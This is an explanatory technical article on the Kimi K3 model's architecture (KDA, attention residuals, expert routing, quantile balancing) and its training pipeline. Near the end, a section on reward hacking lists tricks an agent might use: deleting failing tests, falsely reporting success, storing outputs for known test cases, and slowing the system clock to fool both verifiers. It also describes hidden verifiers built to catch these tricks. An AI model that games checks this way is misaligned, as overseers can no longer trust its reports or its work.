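### Later work on KDA

A later paper by outside researchers, *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026), studies a weakness in KDA's state tracking, which means following something that changes step by step. An example is working out the day of the week after a long series of instructions to move forward by some number of days. A layer can do this by storing the day as a direction and rotating it with each instruction. Standard KDA can shrink and erase what is in its state, but it can't rotate it.

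The proposed remedy is to widen the ranges of two numbers. If a forget rate can go down to −1, it can flip a channel to its mirror image. If β can go up to 2, the delta rule can reverse the old content along a key instead of only erasing it, which is also a reflection. Two reflections in a row make a rotation by twice the angle between the mirrors. The modified layer kept 96–97% of KDA's speed and, on several tracking tasks, performed best on sequences longer than those in training.

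Siems and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and on ordinary language the modified version performed about as well as standard KDA. Either ordinary text rarely needs this kind of tracking, or models of this size can do it in other ways. The modified version also outperformed models with ordinary attention, which offers some independent support for Moonshot's results.

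Other companies have adopted KDA. Siems and colleagues list Upstage, Z.ai and inclusionAI. Raschka describes GLM-5.3-Flash, which combines KDA with compressed attention much as K3 does.

Moonshot kept the 69 KDA layers in K3.1 Pro but changed the other 24, which are MLA layers. According to Raschka, a small additional component in these layers selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each token, and the layer attends only to those. This reduces the number of comparisons in the MLA layers, but the model must still store the earlier tokens because any of them may be among the 2,048 at the next step. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, so Moonshot didn't train it from scratch.

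### Attention Residuals

Attention carries information from one token to another. K3 also differs from most models in how it carries information about a single token from the first layer to the last.

Normally each token has a running total, which in K3 would be a vector of 7,168 numbers. The total starts as the token's embedding, the vector that stands for the token in the model's vocabulary. Each layer takes the total as input and adds its own output to the total. This design, called a residual connection, makes deep networks much easier to train because corrections can pass straight back through the additions to the early layers.

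*Attention Residuals* describes three disadvantages. All earlier outputs count equally, whether or not they are useful to the current layer. A later layer can't recover an individual output from the total. The total also grows with depth, so a late layer has to produce large outputs to have any influence.

Moonshot's alternative, Attention Residuals (AttnRes), gives each layer its own weighted average of the embedding, v₀, and the outputs of the earlier layers, where vᵢ is the output of layer i. Each layer has a learned query w, a vector of the same width. The score of each vᵢ is its dot product with w, after vᵢ is rescaled so that large outputs don't score higher merely because of their size. Softmax turns the scores into weights. For example, three vectors with scores of 2, 0 and 1 would get weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

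This is ordinary attention, but over layers instead of tokens. Softmax is practical here because even a deep model has far fewer layers than a long text has tokens. The query w is the same for every token, but the layer outputs vary from token to token, so the attention weights do too.

The researchers compared several versions on a small model with 16 layers. The loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better:

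| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary running total | 1.766 |
| Learned weights that are the same for every token | 1.749 |
| AttnRes over 8 blocks | 1.746 |
| AttnRes over all earlier outputs | 1.737 |
| The same, with a query that depends on the token | 1.731 |

The last version was the best, but Moonshot didn't choose it. It needs a large extra matrix in every layer, and the model can't calculate a layer's query until it reaches that layer. With fixed queries, the software can calculate many layers' scores together.

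Using all earlier outputs also means sending more data between GPUs. Developers normally spread a large model's layers over many GPUs, and each GPU would have to pass on every output so far instead of one total. Moonshot therefore groups the layers into blocks and adds up the outputs within each block in the ordinary way. A layer then forms its average from the embedding, the sums of the finished blocks and the partial sum of its own block. K3 has seven blocks of 12 layers and one of 9, so even the last layer averages only nine vectors.

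Moonshot measured less than 4% extra training time with block AttnRes when the layers were spread over several GPUs, and less than 2% extra delay in typical use. A model with block AttnRes reached the same loss as an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. That estimate comes from five models with 194 to 528 million active parameters. If it also held for K3, AttnRes would account for a factor of 1.25 in Moonshot's claimed 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2, and the other changes would have to account for the remaining factor of two.

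A larger trial used the Kimi Linear design with 48 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. With AttnRes, the model scored higher on 14 of 15 benchmarks and the same on the other. The biggest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, from 36.9% to 44.4%. That is about 15 more correct answers out of 198 and could easily be partly luck, so the improvement across nearly all the tests is better evidence than any single score.

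The paper also found that AttnRes favors deeper, narrower models. At a fixed training budget, it lowered the best ratio of width to number of layers from about 60 to about 45. K3 also has a lower ratio than K2, 77 instead of 118, because it has 93 layers instead of 61 at the same width. The researchers cautioned against treating their result as a recipe, because a model runs its layers one after another and extra depth makes it slower.

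AttnRes lets anyone with the model's weights see how much each layer draws on each earlier block. In Moonshot's small model, layers relied most on the output just before them, but the embedding kept some weight throughout, and a few layers also drew on much earlier outputs. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) tested whether sources with larger weights matter more by blocking groups of sources and measuring the effect on the model. Removing the sources with the largest average weights often did not do the most damage.

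AttnRes is also used outside Moonshot. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses it with much smaller blocks, each covering four attention layers and the four expert layers that follow them. Its developers found that applying AttnRes to every earlier output without blocks would triple the number of intermediate results to save during training. They kept memory use at the ordinary level by using blocks and recalculating the attention outputs when needed.

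## The expert layers: 896 experts, 16 used per token

The second half of each layer, after attention, is a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. In K3's first layer, all tokens go through the same ordinary feed-forward network. The other 92 layers use experts, in a design Moonshot calls Stable LatentMoE.

Each of those layers has its own router and its own 896 routed experts, so expert 7 in one layer is unrelated to expert 7 in the next. freeCodeCamp's *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (2026) explains that the experts' roles develop during training, can overlap, and need not match labels such as "Python" or "history". The same word can go to different experts in different contexts.

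### One token's path through a layer

A token arrives as a vector x of 7,168 numbers. The layer then does the following:

1. The router computes a score for each of the 896 experts from x. It adds a separate bias to each score and picks the 16 experts with the highest totals.
2. A matrix W↓, which all the routed experts share, turns x into a vector of 3,584 numbers, half the original width.
3. Each of the 16 experts processes this shorter vector and returns another one of the same length.
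4. The layer adds up the 16 results. Their weights, pᵢ, come from the router's original scores, without the biases.
5. The layer normalizes the sum and multiplies it by another shared matrix, W↑, which brings it back to 7,168 numbers.
6. Two shared experts, which process every token, work on x at full width. The layer adds their outputs to the result of step 5.

As a formula:

y = S₁(x) + S₂(x) + W↑ RMSNorm( Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(W↓ x) )

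S₁ and S₂ are the shared experts, Eᵢ is a routed expert, and the sum is over the 16 selected routed experts. RMSNorm is the normalization in step 5.

*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* puts the router after the projection to half width, but freeCodeCamp and Tim Rots's implementation, which follows the technical report, both have it score the full vector. The router can therefore use all the information in the vector to choose experts, even though the experts receive a narrower input.

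Some processing is useful for nearly every token, and without shared experts, many of the 896 routed experts would each have to learn it. The idea of using shared experts to avoid this duplication comes from DeepSeekMoE, an earlier design. The shared experts tend to learn the common processing because they train on every token, though nothing in the code enforces this.

### Why half width makes room for more experts

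Moonshot borrowed the half-width path from Nvidia. In *LatentMoE*, Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the design that gives the most accuracy for a given amount of computation and number of parameters. According to Raschka, K3's version is essentially the same as the one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Running the experts takes time for moving data as well as for arithmetic. A GPU has to read an expert's weights from memory before it can use them, and if only a few tokens use that expert, the reading can take longer than the calculation. The experts are also spread over many GPUs, so the system has to send a copy of the token's vector to every selected expert on another GPU and collect the results.

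Halving the width halves both the number of weights in each expert and the amount of data sent to it. A routed expert in K3 has about 33 million weights, and at full width it would have 66 million. K2 sent each token to 8 experts at the full width of 7,168, or 57,344 numbers per layer if every expert is on a different GPU. K3 sends each token to 16 experts at a width of 3,584, which is also 57,344 numbers. Moonshot could therefore double the number of experts per token without increasing this traffic.

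The two shared matrices add some computation because every token passes through both. Together they have 51 million weights, about as many as one and a half experts. The larger risk is that W↓ discards information the routed experts need. The shared experts still receive the full vector, but the routed ones can't recover what the projection drops. This limits how far a designer can shrink the width to save money.

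LMSYS (2026) reports that no existing GPU program for running experts worked with K3 unchanged, because of the half-width path and K3's new activation function.

### Exploding activations

A token on the routed path goes through four matrix multiplications: W↓, a matrix at the expert's entrance, one at its exit, and W↑. If each tripled the size of a certain pattern of numbers, that pattern would come out 81 times as large. According to freeCodeCamp, the K3 report calls this structure ill-conditioned, which means it can amplify some inputs far more than others, and says activations exploded at K3's scale.

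Very large activations can exceed the range of a low-precision number format. Even when they fit, a single outlier can make its whole block use a coarser scale.

The first of Moonshot's two changes is RMSNorm, the normalization before W↑. It divides a vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared entries. For (6, 8) that is 7.07, so the result is (0.85, 1.13). The vector (60, 80) gives the same result. RMSNorm keeps the relative sizes of the numbers but gives W↑ an input of consistent overall size, whichever 16 experts produced it.

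The second change is inside the experts. An expert multiplies its input by two different matrices, which gives two vectors of 3,072 numbers, the gate g and the value v. Most recent models combine each pair of entries with a function called SwiGLU:

SwiGLU = g × sigmoid(g) × v

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), rises from near 0 for very negative g to near 1 for very positive g, so a negative gate mostly blocks the value v and a positive one lets it through. The value is also multiplied by g itself, so when g and v are both large, the product is much larger than either.

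K3 uses SiTU-GLU (Sigmoid Tanh Unit GLU) instead:

SiTU-GLU = 4 tanh(g/4) × sigmoid(g) × 25 tanh(v/25)

The function tanh(x) is close to x for small x and levels off at 1 or −1. The factor 4 tanh(g/4) is therefore close to g when g is small but never exceeds 4 in size, and the value factor never exceeds 25 in size. Since the sigmoid is at most 1, the product never exceeds 4 × 25 = 100 in size.

| g and v | SwiGLU | SiTU-GLU |
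|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 15.7 | 11.9 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 250,000 | 100.0 |

The two functions are nearly the same for small inputs. The caps lose some information, since gates of 12 and 50 give factors of 3.98 and 4.00, which are hard to tell apart. The bound applies only at this point in the expert. The exit matrix that follows can make the numbers larger again, which is one reason to have RMSNorm as well.

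Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* and freeCodeCamp both cover this part of the report, but neither gives measurements of K3 with and without RMSNorm or SiTU-GLU, or with a different expert width. Moonshot's overall efficiency figure doesn't separate their effects either. The mathematical bound on SiTU-GLU is certain, but there is only Moonshot's word that K3 needed it and that 4 and 25 are good caps.

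### Routing collapse and the fixed-step correction

With 16 of 896 experts used per token, an even split would send each expert one token in 56. Without some correction, the loads drift far from that. An expert that scores slightly higher early in training gets more tokens. Since experts train only on the tokens they process, it improves faster than the others, and its scores rise further. Eventually a few experts process most of the tokens and the rest hardly train at all, a failure known as routing collapse. Uneven loads also slow training, because the other GPUs have to wait for the one with the busiest experts.

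The older remedy adds a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss, so training has to balance good predictions against even loads. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that a strong penalty can make the model worse when it works against expert specialization.

DeepSeek-V3 relied mainly on biases instead. After each training step, the software compares each expert's load with its fair share and moves the expert's bias by a fixed amount. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) writes the rule as:

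bᵢ ← bᵢ + u × sign(1/E − ℓᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the bias of expert i, E is the number of experts, ℓᵢ is the expert's share of all selections, and u is the step size. The sign is +1 for an expert with too few tokens and −1 for one with too many. The biases affect only which experts the router selects, not the weights the layer uses to add up their outputs.

The step is the same size whether an expert is 1% or 1,000% over its share, so a small step takes a long time to correct a large error, and a large step overshoots and makes the load swing back and forth. Su (2026) adds in *MoE World Tour* that DeepSeek's recommended step of 0.001 suits router scores between 0 and 1 and needs retuning for other kinds of scores. Even then, some layers are hard to balance, especially the first few layers and layers in models with very many experts.

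### Quantile Balancing

Su's alternative, Quantile Balancing, calculates how large each bias should be. It treats routing as an assignment problem in which every token gets k experts, every expert gets the same number of tokens, and the total of the scores is as high as possible. The standard solution adds an adjustment to each expert's scores and sends each token to the k experts with the highest results. With the right adjustments, the loads are even. Quantile Balancing uses these adjustments as its biases.

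To find the biases, the software takes one batch of tokens and goes through these steps:

1. For each token, add the current biases to the scores and find the (k+1)-th highest total. This is the cutoff, the level an expert has to beat to be among the token's k experts.
2. For each expert, subtract every token's cutoff from the expert's original score for that token. The results are the expert's margins.
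3. Let q be the number of tokens each expert should get. Sort each expert's margins from high to low, take the (q+1)-th and reverse its sign. That is the new bias, and it leaves exactly q margins above zero, unless there are ties.
4. Subtract the average of all the new biases from each of them. This keeps them centered on zero and doesn't affect the ranking.

Here is an example with six tokens and three experts, A, B and C. Each token uses one expert, so every expert should get two tokens. All biases start at zero, and the cutoff is the second-highest score.

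| Token | Scores for A, B, C | Expert before | Cutoff | Margins for A, B, C | Expert after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | A | 0.3 | 0.6, 0, −0.2 | A |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 | A | 0.4 | 0.4, 0, −0.3 | A |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.5 | A | 0.5 | 0.2, −0.3, 0 | C |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.5 | A | 0.5 | 0.1, −0.4, 0 | C |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 | B | 0.4 | 0, 0.4, −0.2 | B |
| 6 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 | B | 0.3 | 0, 0.3, −0.1 | B |

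At first A gets four tokens, B two and C none. The third-highest margins are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C, so the new biases are −0.2, 0 and 0.1. For token 3, A's total falls to 0.5 and C's rises to 0.6, so the token moves to C. Token 4 also moves to C, which leaves every expert with two tokens. A keeps the two tokens for which it had the largest lead. Centering changes the biases to about −0.17, 0.03 and 0.13 but doesn't change the assignments.

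With the fixed-step rule and a step size of 0.001, the gap between A and C would shrink by 0.002 with each update. If every update used the same six tokens, token 4 would move after 51 updates and token 3 after 101.

In real training, the new biases apply only to the next batch. Su warns against using them on the batch they came from, because a token's route would then depend on later tokens, which the model is supposed to predict. One update doesn't balance the loads perfectly, because the next batch has different scores and the cutoffs also move when the biases change. According to Neurohive, the loads settle within a few steps.

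In general, with n experts, scores sᵢⱼ for token i and expert j, and cutoffs αᵢ, the new bias before centering is:

bⱼ = −quantile₁₋ₖ/ₙ (sᵢⱼ − αᵢ)

For K3, k/n is 16/896, so for each expert the software looks for the margin that about 98.2% of that expert's margins fall below. The biases stay fixed after training.

### A histogram instead of a full sort

One training step can involve millions of tokens spread over many GPUs. For every million tokens, a layer produces 896 million margins, which is far too many to collect in one place and sort at each step.

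Su's workaround was to calculate the biases separately on smaller groups of tokens and average them, so the result depends on how the tokens are grouped. The K3 team used histograms instead. Each GPU divides the range of possible margins into bins and counts how many of each expert's margins fall into each bin. The GPUs then add up their counts. For each expert, the software counts down from the highest bin until it reaches the expert's target number of tokens. The bin where it stops contains the margin it needs, so the error is at most the width of a bin.

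With 1,000 bins per expert, the number given in the ArXivIQ newsletter's summary of the report, that makes 896,000 counts per layer, however many tokens there are. (*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* says a few hundred bins.)

In *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), Neitemeier, Li and colleagues at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, tested how much the averaging matters. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with 256 experts per layer, 6 used per token, and measured how far the busiest expert exceeded its fair share in the worst-balanced layer (MaxVio). With averaged biases, MaxVio was 0.92, meaning that expert received 92% more tokens than its fair share. With the exact quantile for the whole batch, it was 0.74, and the model also predicted text better on all six benchmarks. This supports Moonshot's decision to pool the counts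 from all GPUs, though the comparison didn't include a histogram like K3's and used only one model size and one training run per method.

The same experiment shows a limit of any method that uses one bias per expert. Within the small groups of tokens that GPUs process together, the exact version still had a MaxVio of 5.38, so the busiest expert got more than six times its fair share. These imbalances can cancel out over a whole training step, but they still leave GPUs with uneven work at each moment, so Moonshot needed separate software, MoonEP, to even it out.

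### How well the balancing works

No one outside Moonshot has repeated its training at full scale, but several groups have tried Quantile Balancing on smaller models. Su found that it balanced even the first expert layer, usually the hardest to balance. In most cases it had no clear advantage in layers where the fixed-step rule already worked. K3 still uses an ordinary feed-forward network in its first layer.

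Alibaba's Qwen team tested the methods under harder conditions in *ID Balancing* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), training models with 18.9 billion parameters and 768 experts per layer. When each token used only three experts, the fixed-step rule reached a MaxVio of 211 at its worst, so one expert received about 83% of all tokens. Quantile Balancing calculates new biases from each batch without accumulating past errors, and late in training its biases kept changing more than those of the other methods. Averaging them over time made them steadier but slowed the corrections.

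Jin and colleagues propose a rule that moves each bias in proportion to the load error and adds a correction when the imbalance is getting worse. In the three-expert test, which they ran themselves, the rule cut the worst overload by more than half compared with the best older method. Its advantage grew as the share of experts in use became smaller. K3 uses one expert in 56, a larger share than in any of their main tests, so K3 may have had less to gain from the rule.

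Balanced loads also don't guarantee that every expert is useful. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 60 and 180 billion parameters and 768 experts per layer. The loads looked healthy, but the experts in the lower layers had shrunk so much that switching them all off barely changed the model's quality. The group suspected that AdamW, their optimizer (the method that adjusts the weights), contributed to the problem. Moonshot trained K3 with a different optimizer, so K3 doesn't necessarily have the same defect, but balanced loads alone can't rule it out.

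K3 can use its experts unevenly on some texts even if their use is balanced over a training batch. The very uneven use that qtum measured is compatible with balanced training, because qtum's sample differed from the training mix of text and images, and a fixed bias can't adapt to the difference.

### Adoption in other models

Quantile Balancing was in use before K3 came out. Neitemeier and colleagues cite an April 2026 test in which Larry Dial used it on a 32-billion-parameter model, averaging the biases as Su had suggested.

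A later model, *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), takes Quantile Balancing and SiTU-GLU from K3. It has 128 routed experts per layer and uses 8 per token. Its developers keep separate histograms and biases for text and images, because a layer can look balanced overall while most of the image tokens go to a few experts. They left out the half-width path, and its experts work at the model's full width of 2,048.

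According to *Youtu-VL 2.0*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also has separate biases for text and images, but still adjusts them by a fixed step.

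## How the model was trained

K3's training began with pre-training on text and images. In post-training, the model then learned to follow instructions, use tools and finish long tasks.

### The pre-training data

Moonshot sorts its pre-training text into four domains: web text, code, mathematics and knowledge. Some of the text consists of existing documents that a language model has rephrased. Good text on any one subject is limited, and a model trained on the same passage many times starts to memorize the wording. Rephrasing allows repeated training on the same facts in different sentences. But the rewriting model can introduce errors, which K3 cannot distinguish from the original facts.

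K3 also learned from images and video during pre-training. AI4Industry's *MoonViT-V2*, which offers K3's image encoder as a separate download, lists the kinds of visual data used, including captioned images, documents that mix text and pictures, scanned text, video, web pages, games, 3D objects and engineering designs. Some of the data is code that produces an image, such as SVG, a text format for drawings.

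Other examples teach the model to locate things in an image. Moonshot used both absolute coordinates, counted in pixels, and normalized ones, which are relative to the size of the image. The center of a screenshot 1,000 pixels wide and 800 high would be (500, 400) in absolute coordinates and, for example, (0.5, 0.5) in normalized ones. A model that operates software by looking at the screen has to locate its target for every click.

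### From 8,000 tokens to a million

Moonshot lengthened the training texts in four stages, to 8,000, 64,000, 256,000 and about a million tokens. According to Neurohive, the first two stages made up the main part of pre-training, and the last two belonged to the "cooldown" at the end. Using shorter texts for most of the training reduced the computation needed in K3's 24 full-attention layers, which compare each token with all the earlier ones. The average number of earlier tokens is about 4,096 in an 8,192-token text and about 524,000, or 128 times as many, in a text of 1,048,576 tokens.

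Many documents are shorter than even the first stage's maximum sequence length, so the software packs several into one training sequence. Tim Rots's implementation keeps them separate by blocking attention across document boundaries and resetting the KDA state at each one. Otherwise, a recipe could influence the model's predictions for the text of a court ruling that followed it.

A model can usually predict the next token well from the last few thousand, so training on long texts alone doesn't teach it to use distant information. Moonshot therefore also made artificial long texts by reordering and joining documents and parts of tasks. Solving the resulting tasks requires information from all over the text. For instance, a question at the end might depend on a table near the beginning and a definition in the middle.

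### The learning rate

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights. A high rate gives fast progress early on, but later it makes the weights jump around a good solution instead of settling into it. K3's rate rose to its peak during the first 1% of training and then followed half a cosine wave down:

rate = lowest + ½ × (peak − lowest) × (1 + cos(πp))

Here p is the share of the decline that is complete, from 0 to 1.

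The main alternative to a cosine schedule is warmup-stable-decay (WSD), which keeps the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. WSD is more flexible because the developer can extend the constant phase, or return to it later and continue with new data. A cosine schedule requires the developer to fix the length of the run in advance, because the whole curve depends on it.

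The table compares the two schedules without the warmup. It assumes that both end at zero and that WSD lowers the learning rate evenly over the last tenth of the run.

| Share of the run completed | Cosine rate | WSD rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% of peak | 100% of peak |
| 25% | 85% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 15% | 100% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Over the whole run, the learning rate averages 50% of its peak with cosine and 95% with WSD. A peak that works well for one schedule can therefore be wrong for the other, and using the same settings for both favors the schedule they suit better. Moonshot tuned each schedule separately, and cosine still ended with a lower loss. Neurohive reports this result but not the size of the difference. If it was small, a team that expects to extend its training run might still prefer WSD.

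### Per-Head Muon

Each training step calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the loss. The optimizer turns the gradient into changes to the weights. K2 used MuonClip, which the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes as the existing optimizer Muon with an added safeguard against unstable training. K3 uses another variant of Muon, Per-Head Muon.

Muon works on whole matrices. It first combines recent gradients into a momentum matrix, M, which can be written as UΣVᵀ. U and V contain mutually perpendicular directions, and Σ gives the strength of each one. Usually a few directions are much stronger than the rest and would dominate the update. Muon replaces all the strengths with 1, which leaves UVᵀ, so every direction contributes equally. *Muon-LoGo* (2026) explains that software approximates this step, called orthogonalization, with Newton–Schulz iterations,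 a short series of matrix multiplications.

In the attention layers, the matrix that produces the queries contains the stacked weights of all 96 heads. Ordinary Muon orthogonalizes the whole stack, while Per-Head Muon splits the momentum matrix into 96 blocks and orthogonalizes each one separately.

For example, two heads might have one weight each, with momentum 3 and 0.3. Stacked, they form a single column, and orthogonalizing a single column just scales it to length 1, which gives 0.995 and 0.0995. The first head still changes ten times as fast as the second. If Muon orthogonalizes each head separately, both numbers become 1.

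The same thing happens at full size. K3's stack has 96 × 128 = 12,288 rows and 7,168 columns, and a matrix of that shape has at most 7,168 directions. After orthogonalization, the squares of all its entries add up to the number of directions. The heads share this total of 7,168, an average of about 75 each, but heads with large gradients can get up to 128, which leaves less for the others. With Per-Head Muon, each head's block has 128 rows and its own total of 128, so every head gets an update of the same overall size.

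*Muon-LoGo* gives a more practical reason for the method. When a matrix is spread over several GPUs, the GPUs have to exchange their pieces before they can orthogonalize it as a whole. A GPU that holds complete heads can process them without waiting for the others. The paper proposes a more flexible method, which checks each matrix during training to decide whether processing the pieces separately is good enough. K3 always divides these matrices by head.

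### A vision encoder trained from scratch

K3's image encoder, MoonViT-V2, turns images into vectors that the language model can process like tokens. It is small, with 27 layers and about 0.4 billion parameters. It divides an image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and merges every 2 × 2 group of patches into one token. An image of 3,584 × 3,584 pixels, about the largest it supports, has 65,536 patches and becomes 16,384 tokens, which take up 1/64 of K3's context window.

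Developers usually start from an encoder that can already interpret images, often SigLIP. SigLIP learned through contrastive training to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption, and dissimilar vectors for an image and a caption from a different image. The *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025) says that Moonshot started the first MoonViT from SigLIP's weights. Moonshot instead started MoonViT-V2 from random weights and trained it together with the language model, using only next-token prediction.

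Moonshot compared MoonViT-V2 with MoonViT-3D, an encoder that, unlike MoonViT-V2, started from SigLIP. The researchers tracked the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient at each step. A spike means that one batch of data pushes the weights unusually hard, which can damage what the model has already learned. The SigLIP-based encoder had a consistently higher norm and frequent spikes, while MoonViT-V2 trained smoothly. The two did equally well on vision benchmarks. Moonshot concluded that large multimodal models do not need contrastive training as a first step.

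The experiment may not isolate the effect of the starting weights. MoonViT-V2 uses RMSNorm and has no bias terms (constants added after a matrix multiplication), and AI4Industry lists both under training stability. SigLIP has biases and a different kind of normalization. If MoonViT-3D kept those, its design may have caused some of the spikes.

Diogenes adds that the evidence comes from a 2.8-trillion-parameter model trained on a full collection of text and images, and doesn't necessarily apply to small-scale fine-tuning. A team with much less image data has more to gain from a pretrained encoder.

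### What "2.5 times as efficient" means

As Neurohive explains Moonshot's efficiency claim, K3's training recipe needs about 2.5 times fewer arithmetic operations than K2's to reach the same loss on text kept out of training.

Researchers measure this kind of gain with scaling laws. They train a series of models with increasing amounts of compute and plot each model's final loss against its compute. The points usually lie close to a smooth curve. They then do the same with the older recipe, and the efficiency gain is the ratio between the amounts of compute the two recipes need to reach the same loss. Moonshot first retuned the batch size, the learning rate, the number of tokens per parameter and the model's proportions, because the best values had changed with the architecture.

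A large gain in compute efficiency can correspond to a small reduction in loss. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05 (a made-up but not unusual figure), 2.5 times as much compute lowers the loss by only 4.5%. With the same exponent, a 1% error in measuring one recipe's loss would change the efficiency ratio Moonshot claims from approximately 2.5 to roughly 2.0 or 3.1.

The figure also combines the effects of the new architecture and "refined training and data recipes", according to the abstract of the K3 report. Better training text can lower the loss of any model, so K2 might have achieved part of the gain with the same data. Training K2's architecture with K3's data and recipe would show how much of it.

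Outsiders can't repeat the full comparison because Moonshot hasn't published its training text. Rots's code reproduces K3's total parameter count to within 0.1%, but according to the project, it can't reproduce K3's benchmark scores because neither the training text nor Moonshot's in-house tests are available. The code comes with a trained model of 19.8 million parameters, which shows that the components work together but provides no evidence about efficiency at scale.

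A well-funded laboratory could still test part of the claim by training both architectures on public text at several sizes. Each point on a curve would need its own full training run, because a run with a cosine schedule reaches its final loss only when the learning rate has fully decayed. These runs would test the architecture and the optimizer but not Moonshot's data.

### Learning from examples

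Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on a large collection of example answers. Many were trajectories, which are complete records of a model using tools to work through a complicated task. Specialized models from earlier Kimi generations produced these trajectories, and Moonshot checked them in several rounds with help from human annotators.

K3 therefore learned partly from its predecessors. (Moonshot is also accused of distilling Anthropic's models, meaning that it trained on their output.) Using older models this way is much cheaper than paying experts to write out every step of a long programming task. Verification is essential, though, because the new model will otherwise copy the old one's mistakes.

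### Nine specialist models

The next stage was reinforcement learning. Training one model on many kinds of tasks at once often improves one ability at the expense of another. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) describes this as a seesaw. Moonshot avoided it by training separate specialists in three domains: general tasks, general agents and coding agents. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line.)

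Each domain has three specialists, for low, high and maximum reasoning effort, which makes nine models. The effort levels differ in how many tokens the model may use. Each problem has its own initial token budget, which a multiplier raises or lowers. An attempt that exceeds the budget gets a reward of −1.

Suppose a problem has an initial budget of 20,000 tokens, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the multiplier is 1.5, the limit is 30,000 tokens, so a correct answer that takes 25,000 earns 1. If the multiplier is 1, the same answer exceeds the limit and earns −1, less than a short wrong answer. Training therefore strongly favors answers that stay within the limit. Because each problem has its own budget, Moonshot can require short answers to easy questions without cutting off work on hard ones.

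Moonshot AI first trained the specialists with large budgets, then gradually reduced the multiplier to produce the low-effort ones. These models could therefore start from methods that already worked and learn to shorten them. K3 launched on July 16 with only maximum effort available, and Moonshot promised to add the other two levels later.

During reinforcement learning, the model's scores rose, and so did the average number of steps in which it used a tool. So some of the improvement came with longer work on each task, which costs users more.

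In this kind of training, one slow attempt at a long task can delay a whole batch. Rots's version of the recipe includes partial rollouts, which set an unfinished attempt aside and continue it in a later round. The isolated virtual computers used to train K3 can pause and resume for the same purpose.

Moonshot also varied the harness, the software that gives an agent its tools and basic instructions. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* names Kimi Code, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes. One harness may have a tool for editing a line of a file, while another requires the model to rewrite the file or submit a list of changes. A model trained with only one harness can become dependent on its tool names and formats. The variety also has commercial value, because many programmers who might choose K3 already use one of these products.

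### Making practice tasks

Reinforcement learning required more tasks than Moonshot could find ready-made. According to Neurohive, the company generated many of them from a knowledge graph, a network of linked subjects. The graph ranges from broad fields such as mathematics, chemistry and the humanities to narrow topics such as RoPE or GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips). AI agents expand the graph by searching the web.

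To make a task, the system picks some points in the graph and turns them into keywords. It uses these to find real papers, blog posts and code repositories, and writes a task based on what it found. If it picked RoPE and GPU kernels, for example, it might find a paper that defines RoPE's rotation and a repository with a slow implementation. The task could then be to write a faster kernel that gives the same results.

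The graph helps the system cover many subjects instead of returning to a few popular ones, and the real documents keep it from relying only on a language model's memory. The system still has to produce a reliable way to check the answer. This is easy in the RoPE example, because a program can compare the new kernel's output with the slow version's and time both, but no such test exists for a history essay.

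When work is hard to check automatically, developers often use a generative reward model, a language model that reads and grades the result. According to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report*, K3's training replaced such graders, which can give high grades to fluent but empty answers, with checks on real outcomes. But the parts of Rots's implementation taken from the report also include a generative reward model that works as an agent, so Moonshot seems to have used both.

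### Catching attempts to game the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn behavior that raises its score without accomplishing the task, which is called reward hacking. An agent that has to repair a program might delete the failing test or falsely report that everything works.

Moonshot took precautions against this in what it calls Autonomous Execution Tasks. The agent gets a goal, some background, a list of constraints and a way to have its work checked, but no sample solution or prescribed steps. The reward depends on the final state of the virtual computer, not on what the agent says about its work. If the task was to correct some customer records, the checking program looks for the corrections in the database.

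Two programs, called verifiers, check the agent's work. The agent can use the public verifier while it works, and gets feedback on what is wrong. The hidden verifier tests the finished work on cases the agent hasn't seen. In the RoPE example, the public verifier might test the kernel on texts of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. An agent could pass by storing the right outputs for those two texts, but its kernel would fail when the hidden verifier tested it on a text of 3,000 tokens. Work that passes the public check but fails the hidden one is either a cheat or an honest solution that doesn't generalize, and neither should be rewarded.

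This method can't catch a trick that works on both verifiers. For instance, if both timed the kernel with the virtual computer's own clock, an agent could slow down the clock to make the kernel seem faster than it was. Neurohive's account of the two verifiers gives no figures for how often K3's specialists tried to cheat or how many attempts succeeded.

### Merging nine models into one

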